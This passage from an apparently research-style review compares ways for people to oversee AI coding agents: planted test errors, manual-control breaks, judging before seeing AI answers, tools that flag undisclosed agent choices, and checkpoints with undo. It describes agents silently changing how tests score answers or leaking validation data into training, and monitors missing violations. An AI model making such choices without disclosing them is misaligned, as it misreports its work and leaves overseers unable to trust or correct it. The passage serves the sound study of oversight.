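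Those results support using the monitor as an automated check, but they aren't evidence that people give better consent. The monitor's detection rate of 89% and the approvers' refusal rate of 76% come from different tests, and the approvers saw only correct statements. In real use, a violation that the monitor missed would reach the approver without a statement explaining it. The monitor caught 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps when the activity record was complete, but only 64% when part of the record was missing.

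### Planting test errors

Airport screeners look for weapons that almost never appear. Threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener is then told that it was a test. Screeners see more targets and get feedback, and the airport can measure how many of the inserted threats each screener finds.

Laboratory work gives some reason to expect better detection of real threats too. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets. Most failed, but short periods with common targets and full feedback worked. Afterwards, people kept a better threshold for reporting a target, even when targets were rare and feedback had stopped. The experiments didn't test whether the benefit would last for weeks or carry over from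 pictures to shell commands.

A company could plant commands among an agent's approval prompts that look harmful but, as in Anthropic's trial, would do no damage if approved. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions with 5 harmful ones, the company would have to add about 106 planted prompts for 10% of all prompts to be harmful or look harmful. That would be a considerable burden, so planting them in short bursts may be more practical than doing so constantly.

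Measuring one person's detection rate also takes many planted errors. If a developer stopped 3 out of 20, the estimate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%. The result would apply only to the kinds of error the company planted. Developers might also learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at noticing real ones.

### Returning briefly to manual control

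People who have handed a task to automation may monitor it better after doing the task themselves for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. In three 30-minute flight simulator sessions, participants steered and managed fuel while automation handled the engine.

In the first 40 minutes, all the groups were poor at detecting automation failures. Halfway through the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. Another group did so only if they had been monitoring poorly, and control groups left the task to the automation throughout. After the ten minutes of manual control, the first two groups detected significantly more failures.

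The experiment doesn't show how long the improvement would last beyond those sessions, or whether the practice itself or the change of activity caused it. It's also unclear what the equivalent would be for people supervising a coding agent. Writing code by hand exercises different skills from judging shell commands, so restoring approval prompts for ten minutes might be a closer match. A company that wanted to restore them only for people who were monitoring poorly would first have to measure how well people monitored, perhaps with planted errors.

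Longer periods of manual work could also preserve skill. Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" (1983) is that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to agents and recommend training people to recognise fatigue, rotating overseers and protecting their knowledge of the work.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

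A cognitive forcing function interrupts quick, habitual judgement to make a person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) mentions checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" as examples from medicine and aviation.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of presenting an AI system's suggestions, with 199 participants who made decisions about healthier meals. One design asked people to decide before they saw the suggestion, another showed it only on request, and a third made them wait for it. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than with ordinary suggestions and explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

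Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing an AI system's findings were less likely to agree with them, whether or not the system was right. That looks more like a change in criterion than an improvement in sensitivity.

A developer could write down what a command should change before reading the agent's description of it. But independent work doesn't guarantee detection. In the experiment by Zhang, Guo and Li, most people who first wrote their own message still raised no privacy objection to the agent's version. Writing down the expected changes also takes too long to do for every command, though it may be worthwhile before a database migration.

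### Pointing reviewers to undisclosed choices

An agent may make an important choice without mentioning it. For example, it might change how a test scores answers, or leave out incomplete records and so change which people a study represents. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a tool to point out such choices to the user. The tool takes a record of an agent's run and groups what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported. A language model then reads these groups and picks out a choice the user should confirm.

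Sun and colleagues tested the tool with three models, on 50 cases that contained a choice worth raising and 50 that didn't. They ran this test on altered programs and again on records of real coding sessions:

| Model | Altered programs flagged | False alarms | Real sessions with such a choice flagged | False alarms |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86% | 58% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 22% | 58% | 30% |
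| GLM-5.3 | 76% | 12% | 54% | 16% |

The altered programs still passed their existing tests, so this tool could help with silent defects. But each program contained five changes, and the model only had to decide that something in it needed flagging, so finding a single defect would be harder.

On the real sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged almost everything. GLM-5.3 was more selective, but if 5% of sessions contained a choice worth raising, only about one in seven of its flags would be correct. The real sessions came from cases where the user later objected, so they leave out choices that no user noticed.

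Sun and colleagues also tested the tool in Codex on five research tasks adapted from known problems. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five with the tool and in none without it. In one task, samples derived from the validation data had entered the training data, which made a result look better than it was. Codex itself did the reviewing, so the same model could overlook a problem twice. These tests don't measure whether human reviewers catch more errors when they have the flags.

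### Checkpoints and undo

A checkpoint saves the state of the work so that somebody can return to it. This reduces the harm from a missed error but doesn't help anyone find it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers noticed 45% of silent defects, so even the ability to undo any change could not have helped with the other 55%.

According to Waghmare and Sufi, a change can be undone exactly only if the software saved the complete earlier state, the agent has the authority to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change.

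Undo can also cause new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved file worked every time if nobody had edited the file since the agent did. If somebody had, restoring the whole file erased that person's work in all eight cases. In a code repository, if a colleague had saved a change after the agent's, undoing the latest change removed the colleague's from the branch and kept the agent's. Checking for later edits prevented these losses, but sometimes left a person to sort out the conflict.

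The spacing of checks affects how much work an error spoils. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, found that most current systems leave confirmation until the end of a task. A simple model shows when earlier checks are worth the interruption. Suppose a check takes as much time as *c* steps of the agent's work, each step has a chance *p* of introducing an error, and the user checks every *k* steps. If the user always finds the error and redoes the work since it occurred, the average cost per step is

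*c*/*k* + *pk*/2

The expected time spent on checking and redoing work is lowest when the user checks every *k* = √(2*c*/*p*) steps, where *c* is the length of a check, measured in steps, and *p* is the chance of an error at each step. If a check takes as long as two steps and the error rate is 1%, the user should check every 20 steps. If each check finds only half of the remaining errors, the best interval falls to about 12 steps, because errors go unnoticed for longer and spoil more work. The model covers only errors that the user can repair by redoing work.

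### Comparing the designs

| Design | Errors it can catch | Evidence | Cost in attention |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Ask only about irreversible actions | Deletions, disclosures and other actions that the ranking recognises | In a replay without people, it covered all 29 attack actions but didn't reduce prompts | Depends on where the threshold is |
| Approve a plan | Misunderstood requests and poor approaches | People distrusted flawed and sound plans equally often | One review per task, plus any editing |
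| Show the combined consequence | Violations that depend on earlier steps | People approved fewer unsafe requests than with a log, but the difference is uncertain | About 33 seconds per decision, twice as long as a short prompt |
| Plant test errors | Errors similar to the planted ones | Short periods with common targets and feedback helped in the laboratory | Extra prompts, possibly many |
| Return briefly to manual control | Failures in a task that the person normally monitors | Detection improved after ten minutes of manual work in a simulator | Regular periods of manual work |
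| Judge before seeing the machine's answer | Errors that the person can recognise independently | People followed less wrong advice, but in one study also less good advice | An extra judgement each time, and some frustration |
| Flag undisclosed choices | Silent changes and decisions that the user never approved | Models found many such choices but raised many false alarms; no test with human reviewers | Reading the flags, most of them false if such choices are rare |
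| Checkpoints and undo | None; they limit the damage from errors that somebody finds | Restoration worked in simple cases but could erase later work | Little until something goes wrong |
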